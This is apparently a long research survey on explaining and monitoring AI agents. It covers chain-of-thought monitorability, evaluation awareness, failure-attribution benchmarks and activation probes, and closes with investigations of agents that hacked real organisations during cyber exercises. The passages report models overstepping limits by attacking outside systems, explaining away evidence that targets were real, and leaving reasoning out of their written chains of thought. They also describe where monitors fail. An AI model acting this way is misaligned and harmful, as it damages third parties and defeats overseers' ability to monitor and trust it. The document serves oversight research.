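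The researchers found that these directions picked out a small part of the model's processing, in a band of intermediate layers, whose contents the model could report, change on request and use in flexible reasoning. By reading and altering this part, they found reasoning and reactions that did not appear in the output. This is direct evidence that a chain of thought can omit things the model could have written. But the method is best at finding concepts that fit a single token, and most of the model's processing lies outside this part, so the method can reveal only some of what a transcript leaves out.

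*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a neuroscience commentary on the study. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the study with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic several times while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is closer to a review than to an independent replication. Whether anything in the model is conscious makes no difference to its use for monitoring.

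Anthropic also relies on internal readings to study evaluation awareness in newer models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. It objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

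OpenAI used the chain of thought to study a similar question. In simulated coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The two companies' percentages aren't comparable because the companies used different tasks and definitions. Unlike internal readings, a count based on text could fall in the next model either because that model is less suspicious of tests or just because it writes less.

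### Still the best evidence, for now

There is a strong case for continuing to rely on written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than monitors that could see only the model's actions. Investigators can also use it to learn things that would be hard to learn any other way. When AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, the model sometimes attacked outside targets. In a group of runs chosen because they were likely to produce such attacks, the model always considered in its chain of thought which targets were allowed. Investigators could therefore rule out the possibility that it had never considered the question, which they could not have done from the attacks alone.

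The reasoning revealed less about why Astra went ahead. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, which was true, but AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks. The reasoning gives investigators a hypothesis they can test by changing the scenario. Taking the reasoning at face value is riskier, since models from other companies wrongly stated in earlier security incidents that parts of a real environment were simulated.

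There is also strong evidence, from two organisations, that the chain of thought is becoming a less reliable source. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties AISI tracks in its pre-release tests are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May. OpenAI writes that if future models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. The chain of thought is still the most useful single record of what a model is doing on long, difficult tasks, but it is already unreliable on short ones, and more tasks count as short as models improve.

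Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output, meaning how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward involves no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. It also made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict in models that had not been degraded.

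That is encouraging for monitorability, but it may do less for faithfulness. If a model follows a hint and then invents an argument for the hinted answer, the argument is still highly informative about the answer. The reward could strengthen that link without getting the model to mention the hint.

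## Why a series of actions is harder to explain than a single answer

A chain of thought that named the hint would explain only one answer. An agent gives dozens or hundreds of answers in a row, most of them tool calls, and people usually want to know why the whole run ended as it did.

### Predictions and trajectories

Researchers designed most explanation methods for a single prediction, *y* = *f*(*x*). In the case of a mortgage, *x* is the application, *f* is the bank's model and *y* is the decision. The application is complete before the model runs, and the decision is right or wrong on its own. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, contrast this with an agent's trajectory:

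τ = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T)

Here *s*, *a* and *o* are the state, action and observation at each step. For an agent built on a language model, the state is mostly the text in the model's input. Success or failure is a property of the whole trajectory, so a step can be sensible in itself and still contribute to a failure.

The model still computes each action from the current state, so researchers can treat every step as a separate prediction, *a* = *f*(*s*), and explain it with existing methods. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that such explanations can be informative, but only together with the state the agent was in, the other actions available to it, and some way of combining the explanations into an account of the whole run.

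SHAP, a widely used explanation method, is difficult to apply to a series of actions. It scores each input by how much the result changes when that input joins different combinations of the others. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations. For a mortgage decision, every combination makes sense, because the bank can estimate the decision even without knowing the applicant's income. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the parts of an agent depend on each other too strictly for this. If the agent never looks up a booking, for example, the later steps have nothing to work with, so most combinations have no meaningful result to compare.

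### A wrong refund

Consider an invented example. An airline has cancelled a customer's flight to Lisbon, and the customer asks the airline's service agent for help.

| Step | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The agent reads the refund policy. Passengers on cancelled flights get their money back, unless they paid with a travel voucher, in which case they get a new voucher | The customer mentioned a cancelled flight |
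| 5 | The agent looks up the booking but doesn't open the payment page | The customer wants another flight, not a refund |
| 40 | A second model summarises the history, which has grown too long, and leaves out the exception for vouchers | Nobody has mentioned a voucher |
| 61 | The agent finds no free seats before Monday, and the customer asks for a refund instead | The other flights are full |
| 78 | The agent sees that the customer paid with a voucher, and refunds €400 to a bank card | The summary contains no exception for vouchers |

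The refund is a mistake, because the customer should have received a new voucher. Every explanation in the right-hand column is correct, but none explains the mistake. The agent paid cash because the exception had dropped out of its history 38 steps earlier, when nobody knew it would matter.

An agent's failure over a series of actions is hard to explain because the run is long, the environment responds to the agent, some causes are in text stored outside the model, early choices affect later ones, and several models contribute to the failure.

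### How errors add up

Suppose a method explains each step correctly 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent. The chance that all its explanations are right over 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula, *p*ᵗ, for the chance that a model completes *t* steps without a mistake. If a method explains each step correctly 99% of the time, its chance of explaining every step correctly falls below half at 69 steps. For a 95% chance over 100 steps, it could get only about one step in 2,000 wrong.

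The errors probably aren't independent. A method that can't explain one kind of step would tend to fail on many similar steps in the same run, which would leave more runs with no errors. At the extreme, if all the errors fell in one run out of 100, the explanations of the other 99 would be perfect. But 99% accuracy is much higher than current tools such as attribution graphs achieve.

A longer series of actions mainly increases the delay between using a system and understanding what it did. A service agent may handle thousands of customers while investigators are still working through one conversation. Zhu and colleagues add that when a system handles many requests at once, investigators must also work out which of the overlapping records belong to the request that failed.

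### Causes outside the model

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, whereas a mortgage model's decision doesn't change the application. In the example, the customer asked for a refund only because the search for seats came back empty. If there had been a free seat on Friday, the same agent with the same faulty summary would have rebooked the customer, and nobody would have noticed anything wrong. Part of the explanation is therefore the airline's seat inventory, which no study of the model would include. This widens the gap in scope, and also the gap in time, because developers can't examine every path before release when the paths depend on future events.

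An investigator also cannot count on seeing the failure again. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that the company's agents behaved differently from run to run, even with identical prompts.

Other causes are in stored text. The airline's full policy was in a file, but by step 78 the agent was working from a summary of it. The summary came from context compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier history with a summary when its working text grows too long. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* acknowledges that compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), what is kept depends on what the summarising model rates as important at that moment. The summary is then the agent's only record of that part of the run, and the next summary builds on it, as *Prune the Summary, Not the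 History* (2026) notes.

Conditions like the voucher exception seem especially easy to lose. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries dropped 36.8% of the users' rules about what the agent should leave alone, but only 6.2% of their descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover a description of the product by rereading its own files, but a rule may exist only in the original conversation. The airline agent could have reopened the policy, but nothing in the summary indicated that it should. Agents occasionally add false rules, too. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that a small share of summaries contained rules that contradicted the record, such as an approval requirement that nobody had set.

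*You don't need long context* (2026) argues that agents can complete many long tasks without keeping their whole history in view. That may well be right, but an investigator who wants to know why an agent broke a rule still needs the history. The model's activations at step 78 would be little help, because they would presumably show the model correctly applying the policy as it appeared in its input. Stored text widens the gap in scope more directly than anything else in the example.

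### Early choices and shared responsibility

If the agent had opened the payment page at step 5, the word "voucher" would have been in the history at step 40, and the summarising model might have kept the exception. Zhu and colleagues describe a general pattern in which an error at step *t* limits the agent's reasoning at *t* + 2, influences its choice of tool at *t* + 4, and becomes a visible failure only at *t* + 7. An accurate explanation of the last action can therefore miss the original error. Chaduvula and colleagues call this pattern a "slow failure", because inconsistencies build up while the individual steps look reasonable. A "fast failure", in which one wrong choice ruins the run, is usually easier to see.

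Earlier mistakes can also cause new ones. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into a model's history, the model made more mistakes in later turns. But models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

Early choices widen the gap in depth. Step 5 influences step 78 through thousands of runs of the model and a summary written by another model. An attribution graph covers only one run, so even a perfect graph for the refund would stop far short of the payment page.

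That other model also makes it harder to tell what caused a failure. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this by having one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke a company rule in 1 of 15 runs when it used its own summaries, and in 8 of 15 when it used summaries by a DeepSeek model. The samples are small, but the acting model was the same in both cases, so studying it alone would not have revealed the cause.

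Larger systems have more such handovers. A lead agent may give parts of a job to subagents. Anthropic says each subagent processes tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, so the lead agent then acts on work it hasn't seen. Anthropic also found with its research system that small changes to the lead agent can alter the subagents' behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

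Even good explanations of each component may not fit together. One might be a set of highlighted pixels, another a list of influential words and a third a log of actions, and Zhu and colleagues note that there is no common scale for deciding which component contains the fault. People may then blame a human supervisor who had little control over the outcome, which Zhu and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone". Shared responsibility widens the gap in scope. It also widens the gap in time, because some tools need separate preparation for each model. For example, researchers would have to train one natural language autoencoder for the service agent and another for the model that writes its summaries.

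### Whether only a few steps matter

One objection is that nobody needs to explain all 78 steps. The account of the wrong refund uses only five, and at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of explaining all five correctly is about 95%.

Some evidence suggests that the cause of an agent's action often comes shortly before it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, labelled the main cause of an agent's behaviour in 1,351 runs. On average, the cause came two to four components before the action it explained, where a component is an item such as a message or a tool call with its result. But the greatest distance was 23 components, and most of the runs were short, averaging between 7 and 22 components depending on the source. The distances could be much greater in runs that last for hours.

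A useful explanation can leave out most of an agent's run, but investigators first have to find the steps that matter, which is difficult even when they know that something went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which one early decision causes the failure, and calls tracing them by hand prohibitively expensive.

*DeFA* (2026) reasonably treats a step as decisive if the agent could have acted correctly at that point and the run would then have succeeded. In its example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two rankings at step 16 and outputs the resulting count at step 19. The test places the failure at step 16, although the wrong answer appears only at step 19.

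The test is harder to apply to the airline case. Keeping the exception at step 40 would probably have prevented the mistake. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), restoring a lost constraint prevented the violation in the same task and environment. But opening the payment page at step 5 or rereading the policy just before the refund might also have worked. When several steps pass the test, DeFA compares how directly each one explains the failure, which is a matter of judgement. In other cases, no single step passes. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows for several steps to cause a failure jointly, so correcting one might not prevent it.

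Later steps can also be misleading. Rafi (2026) warns in *FALAT* that an action may look wrong only because it depends on an earlier error. Someone who checked each step of the refund against the policy would find a clear violation at step 78 and might stop there.

AI models can help with the search, but not yet dependably. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that five recent commercial models named the faulty step in 43–52% of failed runs averaging nine steps, and in 25–39% of those averaging 29 steps. That is far better than guessing, but the models were told that each run had failed. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. The airline might not know that anything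 had gone wrong, because the refund tool would have reported success.

### What agents leave behind

In one respect, agents are easier to explain than single answers. When a chatbot gets a refund question wrong in one reply, the record may contain only the question and the reply, and any intermediate mistake is in the activations. An agent acts through tools, so many of its intermediate results appear in text. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) lists plans, tool inputs and outputs, memory events and messages between agents among the things investigators can examine.

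With a complete log, the airline could solve its case without any interpretability tools. An employee who suspected the summary could compare it with the original policy and see within minutes that the exception was missing. Anthropic had a similar experience with its research system. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search queries, poor sources or broken tools. After they added full tracing, they could diagnose the failures.

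Logs can also support explanations for people who aren't engineers. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues' *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that breaks the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, the method checks whether the agent acts as if a requirement has been met, and whether anything in the log supports this. It counts a requirement as met only if it can point to a specific place in the log. A mismatch shows where the agent went beyond its evidence, but not whether its final answer was wrong.

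This advantage exists only if someone kept the log. According to Zhu and colleagues, few deployed systems keep detailed records of reasoning, intermediate states and exchanges between agents. If the airline saved only the text in the agent's input at the end, the original policy would be missing and the refund would look correct.

Logs also show what a model did much better than why it did it. The wrong refund is easier to explain than many errors because its main cause was a missing sentence, which anyone can find by comparing two texts. If the summary had kept the exception and the agent had still paid cash, the log would show that it broke the rule. The reason might be in its chain of thought, but if it wasn't, investigators would have to look in the model's activations.

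## Experiments on explaining agents

Few experiments use both an agent's log and its activations. Researchers who work with logs mostly try to find where a run went wrong, while those who work with activations study what a model was computing at one step. The airline would need to know what its agent was computing if the agent had read the voucher rule and broken it anyway.

### A checklist for airline agents

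Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with diagnosis from logs. They began with a task that suits attribution, sorting job adverts into IT jobs and others. They applied SHAP and a similar method called LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on slight variations of one advert. The results were sensible, as "software" pushed predictions towards IT and "accounting" pushed them away. The researchers then checked whether the words kept the same order of importance when the adverts were altered slightly, which is necessary for a reliable explanation but does not show that it is correct. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order, was 0.86 for a simple word-based classifier and 0.61 for a small neural network.

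The agent experiments used 50 customer-service tasks from the benchmark TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent searches, changes and cancels bookings, and 33 web research tasks from AssistantBench. OpenAI's o4-mini did the airline tasks and GPT-4.1 the web tasks. GPT-5, which was not given the outcome of the runs, then checked each log against six rules covering, for example, whether the agent chose suitable tools, called them correctly and kept track of the facts.

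Losing track of the facts was the best predictor of failure on the airline tasks. GPT-5 flagged it in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents usually recover from them.

The rates come from small samples, 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although Chaduvula and colleagues elsewhere count 22 failures and 28 successes. With six rules to choose from, a difference this large in one of them could be due to chance. AssistantBench provides even less evidence, because the agent succeeded on only two tasks. GPT-5 flagged a poor choice of tool in about half of the failures and in neither of the successes. Even if the flag were unrelated to success, both successes would go unflagged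 about a quarter of the time.

To try SHAP on agents, the researchers reduced each airline run to its six flags, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. This identified which rules mattered most across all the runs, but not where any one run had failed. SHAP couldn't have located a failure, because it was explaining the simple model rather than the agent, and the six flags contain no information about individual steps. Chaduvula and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that attribution can't diagnose agents.

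They also did not compare GPT-5's diagnoses with faulty steps that people had identified. The experiment tests only which kinds of error tend to accompany failure, although they say that their checklist "consistently localizes" breakdowns.

### Explanations that cite the log

Vineis and colleagues checked their explanations against human work. For each requirement in the user's goal, their method compares what the agent treats as settled with what the log supports. It records separately whether the support comes from the agent's own text and whether it comes from tool results.

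For example, a user asks which of two films came out first, and the agent looks up only one release date before answering. The method labels this "ungrounded" because the agent treated the second date as settled with no evidence of either kind. If a tool had returned both dates and the agent had kept searching, the label would be "missed external evidence". Each requirement gets three yes-or-no answers at every step. Four of the eight possible combinations are mismatches between what the agent did and what it had evidence for.

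A language model proposes the answers and cites log entries for them. Ordinary code then rejects any citation that points to a missing entry or the wrong kind of entry. Finally, the language model writes a plain-English explanation from the resulting table, without going back to the raw log.

The researchers collected 548 runs by three agents on question-answering tasks. For 32 of these, a person built the same table by hand. The method reproduced 82% of the hand-made entries on average, while the same language model reproduced only 6% when it filled in the table in one go. An entry with even one wrong citation counted as an error. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is small, and a stronger one might do much better without the method. The method's score fell to 64% on runs whose logs lacked explicit tool calls, so it depends heavily on good records.

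More worryingly, human and AI raters disagreed about the explanations that the language model wrote directly from the log. People rated only 22% of these favourably overall, compared with 97% of the method's explanations, while an AI judge rated 83% and 91% favourably. People rated fewer than half of the direct explanations favourably for accuracy. An AI-written account of a log can therefore be inaccurate and still get a favourable rating from an AI judge, which matters when investigators have AI read logs for them, as in the Hugging Face case.

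Vineis and colleagues asked people only to rate the explanations, not to use them. The study doesn't show whether the explanations would help a reader find an agent's mistake faster, or notice one at all.

### Which agent, and which step?

Benchmarks for failure attribution test a narrower skill with clearer answers. A model, called the judge, reads the log of a failed run and names the agent and the step that caused the failure. The best-known benchmark is Who&When, which Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each run is labeled with its first decisive error, according to *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*.

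This is the benchmark on which Zheng and colleagues tested five commercial models in October 2026. The best scores, including those for naming the agent, were:

| What the judge had to name | Short runs (9 steps on average) | Long runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible agent | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
| The exact step | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

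Judging from the percentages, the test sets held only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the 39.3% represents 11 runs. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) confirms that the step is harder to identify than the agent. It introduces a specialised method that beats its competitors at naming the step, and finds the same gap for every method it compares. The agent's name may be enough for an engineer deciding which component to repair, but explaining why the agent acted as it did requires knowing the step.

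A near miss can still help, because an engineer can read the surrounding steps. *DeFA* reports that a simple method that reads a run one step at a time named the exact step in 27.2% of Who&When runs and came within three steps in 60.9%. A three-step margin is loose for short runs, since three steps on either side can cover seven steps of a nine-step run. On the long runs, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports many misses of more than 30 steps for methods that used a small Qwen model.

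Labelling failures by hand is slow, and people can disagree about which error was decisive. A successor, Who&When Pro, avoids both problems by creating failures with known causes. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the developers took successful runs, inserted an error at one step, and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks.

Inserted errors, however, can be too easy to recognise. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that used only the words in each step, with no information from the rest of the run. On 311 runs by one of the benchmark's agents, it found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, given whole runs, found it in 58.8%. In almost all of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless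 of its content, was 99.7% accurate.

Judges trained on this data learned the shortcut. Two small open models scored almost 100% after training. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without changing the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about four.

They also examined AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes inserted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. The judge reads progressively longer portions of the run and has to flag the failure at the turn where it begins.

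| Method | Inserted errors (108 runs) | Natural failures (55 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees the words of one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Probe on the activations of Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The probe has the best overall score, 62.0%, only because two-thirds of the failures were inserted artificially. Some of the difference between the columns may come from the tasks, since all the coding failures were inserted and most of the natural failures came from other tasks. Even so, an airline would care about the right-hand column, where the best methods tested found the faulty turn slightly more than half the time.

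Benchmarks made only of natural failures are still small. *CatchBench* (2026) describes one with 200 failed runs labelled by experts and another with 204 failures by agents that operate a computer. Better logs would probably help as much as better judges. Zheng and colleagues cite work on the TraceElephant benchmark, which found that judges did substantially better when they could see the complete record of a run.

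### Reading the model before it acts

Logs record an agent's action only after the agent has taken it. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to use the model's activations to give a warning just before the action. Both work at Barclays, and they have in mind agents that place trades or send instructions to clients.

Researchers studied two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, on recorded conversations in which an assistant uses tools. At each step, they averaged the model's activations over the 32 tokens just before the assistant's next move. Sparse autoencoders turned the averages from several layers into features. One probe used these features to predict whether the step required a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call would be low, medium or high risk.

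| Probe | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| How risky is the call? | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk, if the probe always answered "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The last row is calculated from the published counts. The risk probe is hardly more accurate than one that never raises an alarm, because most tool calls only look something up. But it caught 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, so it is more useful than its accuracy suggests. However, the researchers assigned the risk levels by keyword, counting "send email" as high risk, for example. On a different benchmark, the probe rated every step of one trading session as high risk, including two that only retrieved information.

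When GPT-OSS ran the tasks itself, it failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that required one, and the tool probe flagged about three-quarters of these omissions. The model may have represented the need for a tool internally but failed to act on it, or the probe may have merely learned which kinds of request tend to need tools. The labels of the probe's top features for GPT-OSS favour the second explanation. They include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which describe the subject of a conversation better than a decision to use a tool.

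Tatsat and Shater also ran an ablation test, setting the most important features to zero. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed the probe's answer at four of ten steps. For Gemma, removing 200 features reversed it at one of ten. Removing random features had almost no effect. But they gave the altered features only to the probe and didn't rerun the model with them, so the test shows which features the probe relies on, but not whether the model relies on them. They acknowledge this and leave interventions on the model to future work.

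Probes on the raw activations did better on the original data, with 81.8% and 81.0% for tool need. DeepMind had found much the same with harmful prompts. Tatsat and Shater keep the autoencoder because an auditor can see which features triggered a warning. That is a reasonable trade if the feature labels are informative, but one of the top features for risk is labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", and it is hard to see how an auditor would use that.

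### Features averaged over a whole turn

Tatsat and Shater examined short stretches of text just before an action. Long transcripts are harder to analyze because a sparse autoencoder produces a separate set of features for every token. Even short transcripts can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or particular word choices, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026).

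Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations first. If a turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, has *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, they compute

*x̄* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n*

and train the autoencoder to reconstruct *x̄*. A turn of 300 tokens, with 128 active features per token, would normally give 38,400 feature activations to look through. The averaged version gives 128.

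Averaging also changes which features appear. Information about a specific word varies from token to token and mostly cancels out, but the topic, the tone or a persistent intention remains because it is present throughout. In one test, an assistant said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The correct answer is 88. The ordinary autoencoder found features for digits and numerical reasoning, while the averaged one found a feature for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle.

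Averaging features over a turn loses detail. A feature with strength 10 on only three tokens of a 300-token turn has an average strength of 0.1, a tenth of the average for a feature with strength 1 on every token. Those three tokens could be the part of a tool call that sends money to the wrong account. Der and colleagues measured this loss by giving an AI judge the features of one turn and asking it to pick that turn out of ten. The judge succeeded 95.0% of the time with ordinary features and 73.9% with averaged ones. But when asked which list of features described a turn more completely, it preferred the averaged ones in 79.7% of comparisons.

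Averaging makes attribution graphs for long conversations much smaller. With 128 features at each of four layers, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 128,000 possible nodes if each token is counted separately, but about 5,000 if each turn is. The researchers built such a graph for a 14-turn chat in which the model first refused a request, later complied, and finally repeated itself. After automatic pruning, the graph still had about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 arrows, and they selected a readable part by hand. That part linked the repetition to a feature for attempts to bypass safety rules, and linked that feature to earlier turns about nuclear weapons and AI safety. A graph built from ordinary features, summed over each turn, led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON" instead.

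This example covers a single conversation, and its arrows are approximations. To check the approximation, Der and colleagues altered features in 300 other conversations. The predicted effects agreed well with the real ones, though the agreement was weaker in longer conversations and weaker for averaged features than for ordinary ones.

Another of their tests is close to what an investigator of an agent would want. They wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different rule. They then asked eight questions, each related to one rule, and measured how much of the model's response the graph attributed to each paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. When a user expressed hopelessness, the share of the paragraph about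 a suicide hotline rose from 6.2% to 7.2%, still below the 8.3% it would have if all 12 paragraphs counted equally. Ordinary features did about equally badly, and the airline could not have used either kind to tell which of its rules the agent was following.

All of these experiments used ordinary chats and Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. Der and colleagues suggest that averaging could also work with natural language autoencoders, but they haven't tried it.

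### Logs and activations together

Zheng and colleagues come closest to using both kinds of evidence. They asked commercial models to find the faulty step, and also ran seven small open models on the same logs and trained probes on those models' activations. Prompting Qwen 7B directly identified the right step in at most 14.3% of the short runs, while a probe on its activations identified it in 47.6%, close to the best commercial model's result. On the long runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

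They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The name overstates the finding a little, because the probe was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark and the model was not. Some of the probe's advantage may come from those labels.

An intervention provides better evidence. The researchers found attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, that tended to focus on the faulty step, and heads that strongly influenced the model's answer. They took a vote among the first group and added the result to the output of the second. Qwen 7B's accuracy on the short runs rose to 30.2%, so the model had some usable information that it wasn't expressing. On the long runs, accuracy rose only to 10.7%.

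But these activations came from a model reading about a failure. The agents that failed ran on GPT-4o, whose weights are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can examine what it computed at the faulty step. A complete explanation of the rule-breaking in the hypothetical airline example would need a log to find the faulty step, the agent's own activations at that step, and an intervention that made the agent act differently. None of these studies includes all three. Researchers could attempt such an explanation with an agent built on an open model, since they could record its activations during the run.

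The agents and models in these experiments are also well behind those in use in late 2026.

| Study or benchmark | Model under study | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Chaduvula and colleagues | o4-mini and GPT-4.1 | 83 airline and web tasks |
| Vineis and colleagues | Mostly Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question answering with tools |
| Who&When | GPT-4o | Runs of 9 or 29 steps on average |
| Tatsat and Shater | GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B | Recorded tool-use conversations |
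| Der and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Chats and long documents |

The experiments use models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 only to judge older agents' runs. None covers an agent that works for hours, compacts its own history several times or takes part in a large group like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Vineis and colleagues' method scored 94% on runs of more than 30 steps, but only four runs were that long.

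Newer agents might be easier or harder to explain. Their runs are longer, and if they follow the trend of GPT-6 Astra, they write down less of their reasoning. But better models should be better judges, and a capable agent may make fewer of the small, harmless errors that can distract from the decisive one.

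## Investigations of real incidents involving agents

Two investigations from August and September 2026 examined the kind of run those experiments left out. Anthropic studied a single agent, built on Claude Mythos 5, that took about 1,880 actions in one run and had its history compacted twice. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. In both cases agents had harmed real organisations, and investigators had to work out why afterwards. They learned a good deal about what drove the single agent, but much less about what drove the group of OpenAI agents.

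### A claim that Anthropic withdrew

Developers test their models' hacking ability with exercises in simulated networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three models had reached the real internet during such exercises and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises. In the run that came to worry Anthropic most, Mythos 5 took harmful actions that affected 15 outside systems and got into a security company's database.

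At first Anthropic attributed this to a mistaken belief. Mythos 5 had briefly considered that the systems might be real, then reasoned its way back to the view that they were simulated. The company therefore called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software in which a model runs.)

The evidence that the model held this belief was its written reasoning. Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the claim, writing that it should not have said so much about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The company now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and was reckless about the possible harm.

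Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for incidents, but they missed a set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

### Four kinds of evidence

The September assessment draws on four methods, including reading the agent's actions, reading its chain of thought and asking it follow-up questions. To ask a question, the researchers cut the transcript off, inserted a message from a person and recorded the model's answer. This imitates an interruption, and researchers can repeat it at any point in the run. But the answers depended on the wording of the question. "What's going on?" often produced a different account from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

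To compare the model's words with its activations, they used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, and a simpler tool called the template lens. For each word *w*, the template lens starts from an average over a large body of text:

*t*_w = average of the activations just before *w*

The tool then measures how closely a new activation resembles *t*_w. A high score for "perhaps" means the model is in a state like the one that usually comes before "perhaps", even if it goes on to write something else. It gives only a score for each word, so the tool can suggest doubt without showing what the doubt is about.

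The fourth method is resampling. The researchers edit the transcript, restart the model from that point many times, and have another model judge how often it still takes the harmful action. To follow the model for several turns, they use a Claude model to simulate the tools. The edits leave most of the transcript unchanged, so the model may misbehave partly because the earlier text already contains misbehaviour.

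Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is surprising after the July mistake, and in this case the resampling experiments were more informative.

### Evidence that the model explained away

The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. They showed each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, the agent clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the environment as simulated in 72% of its actions and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

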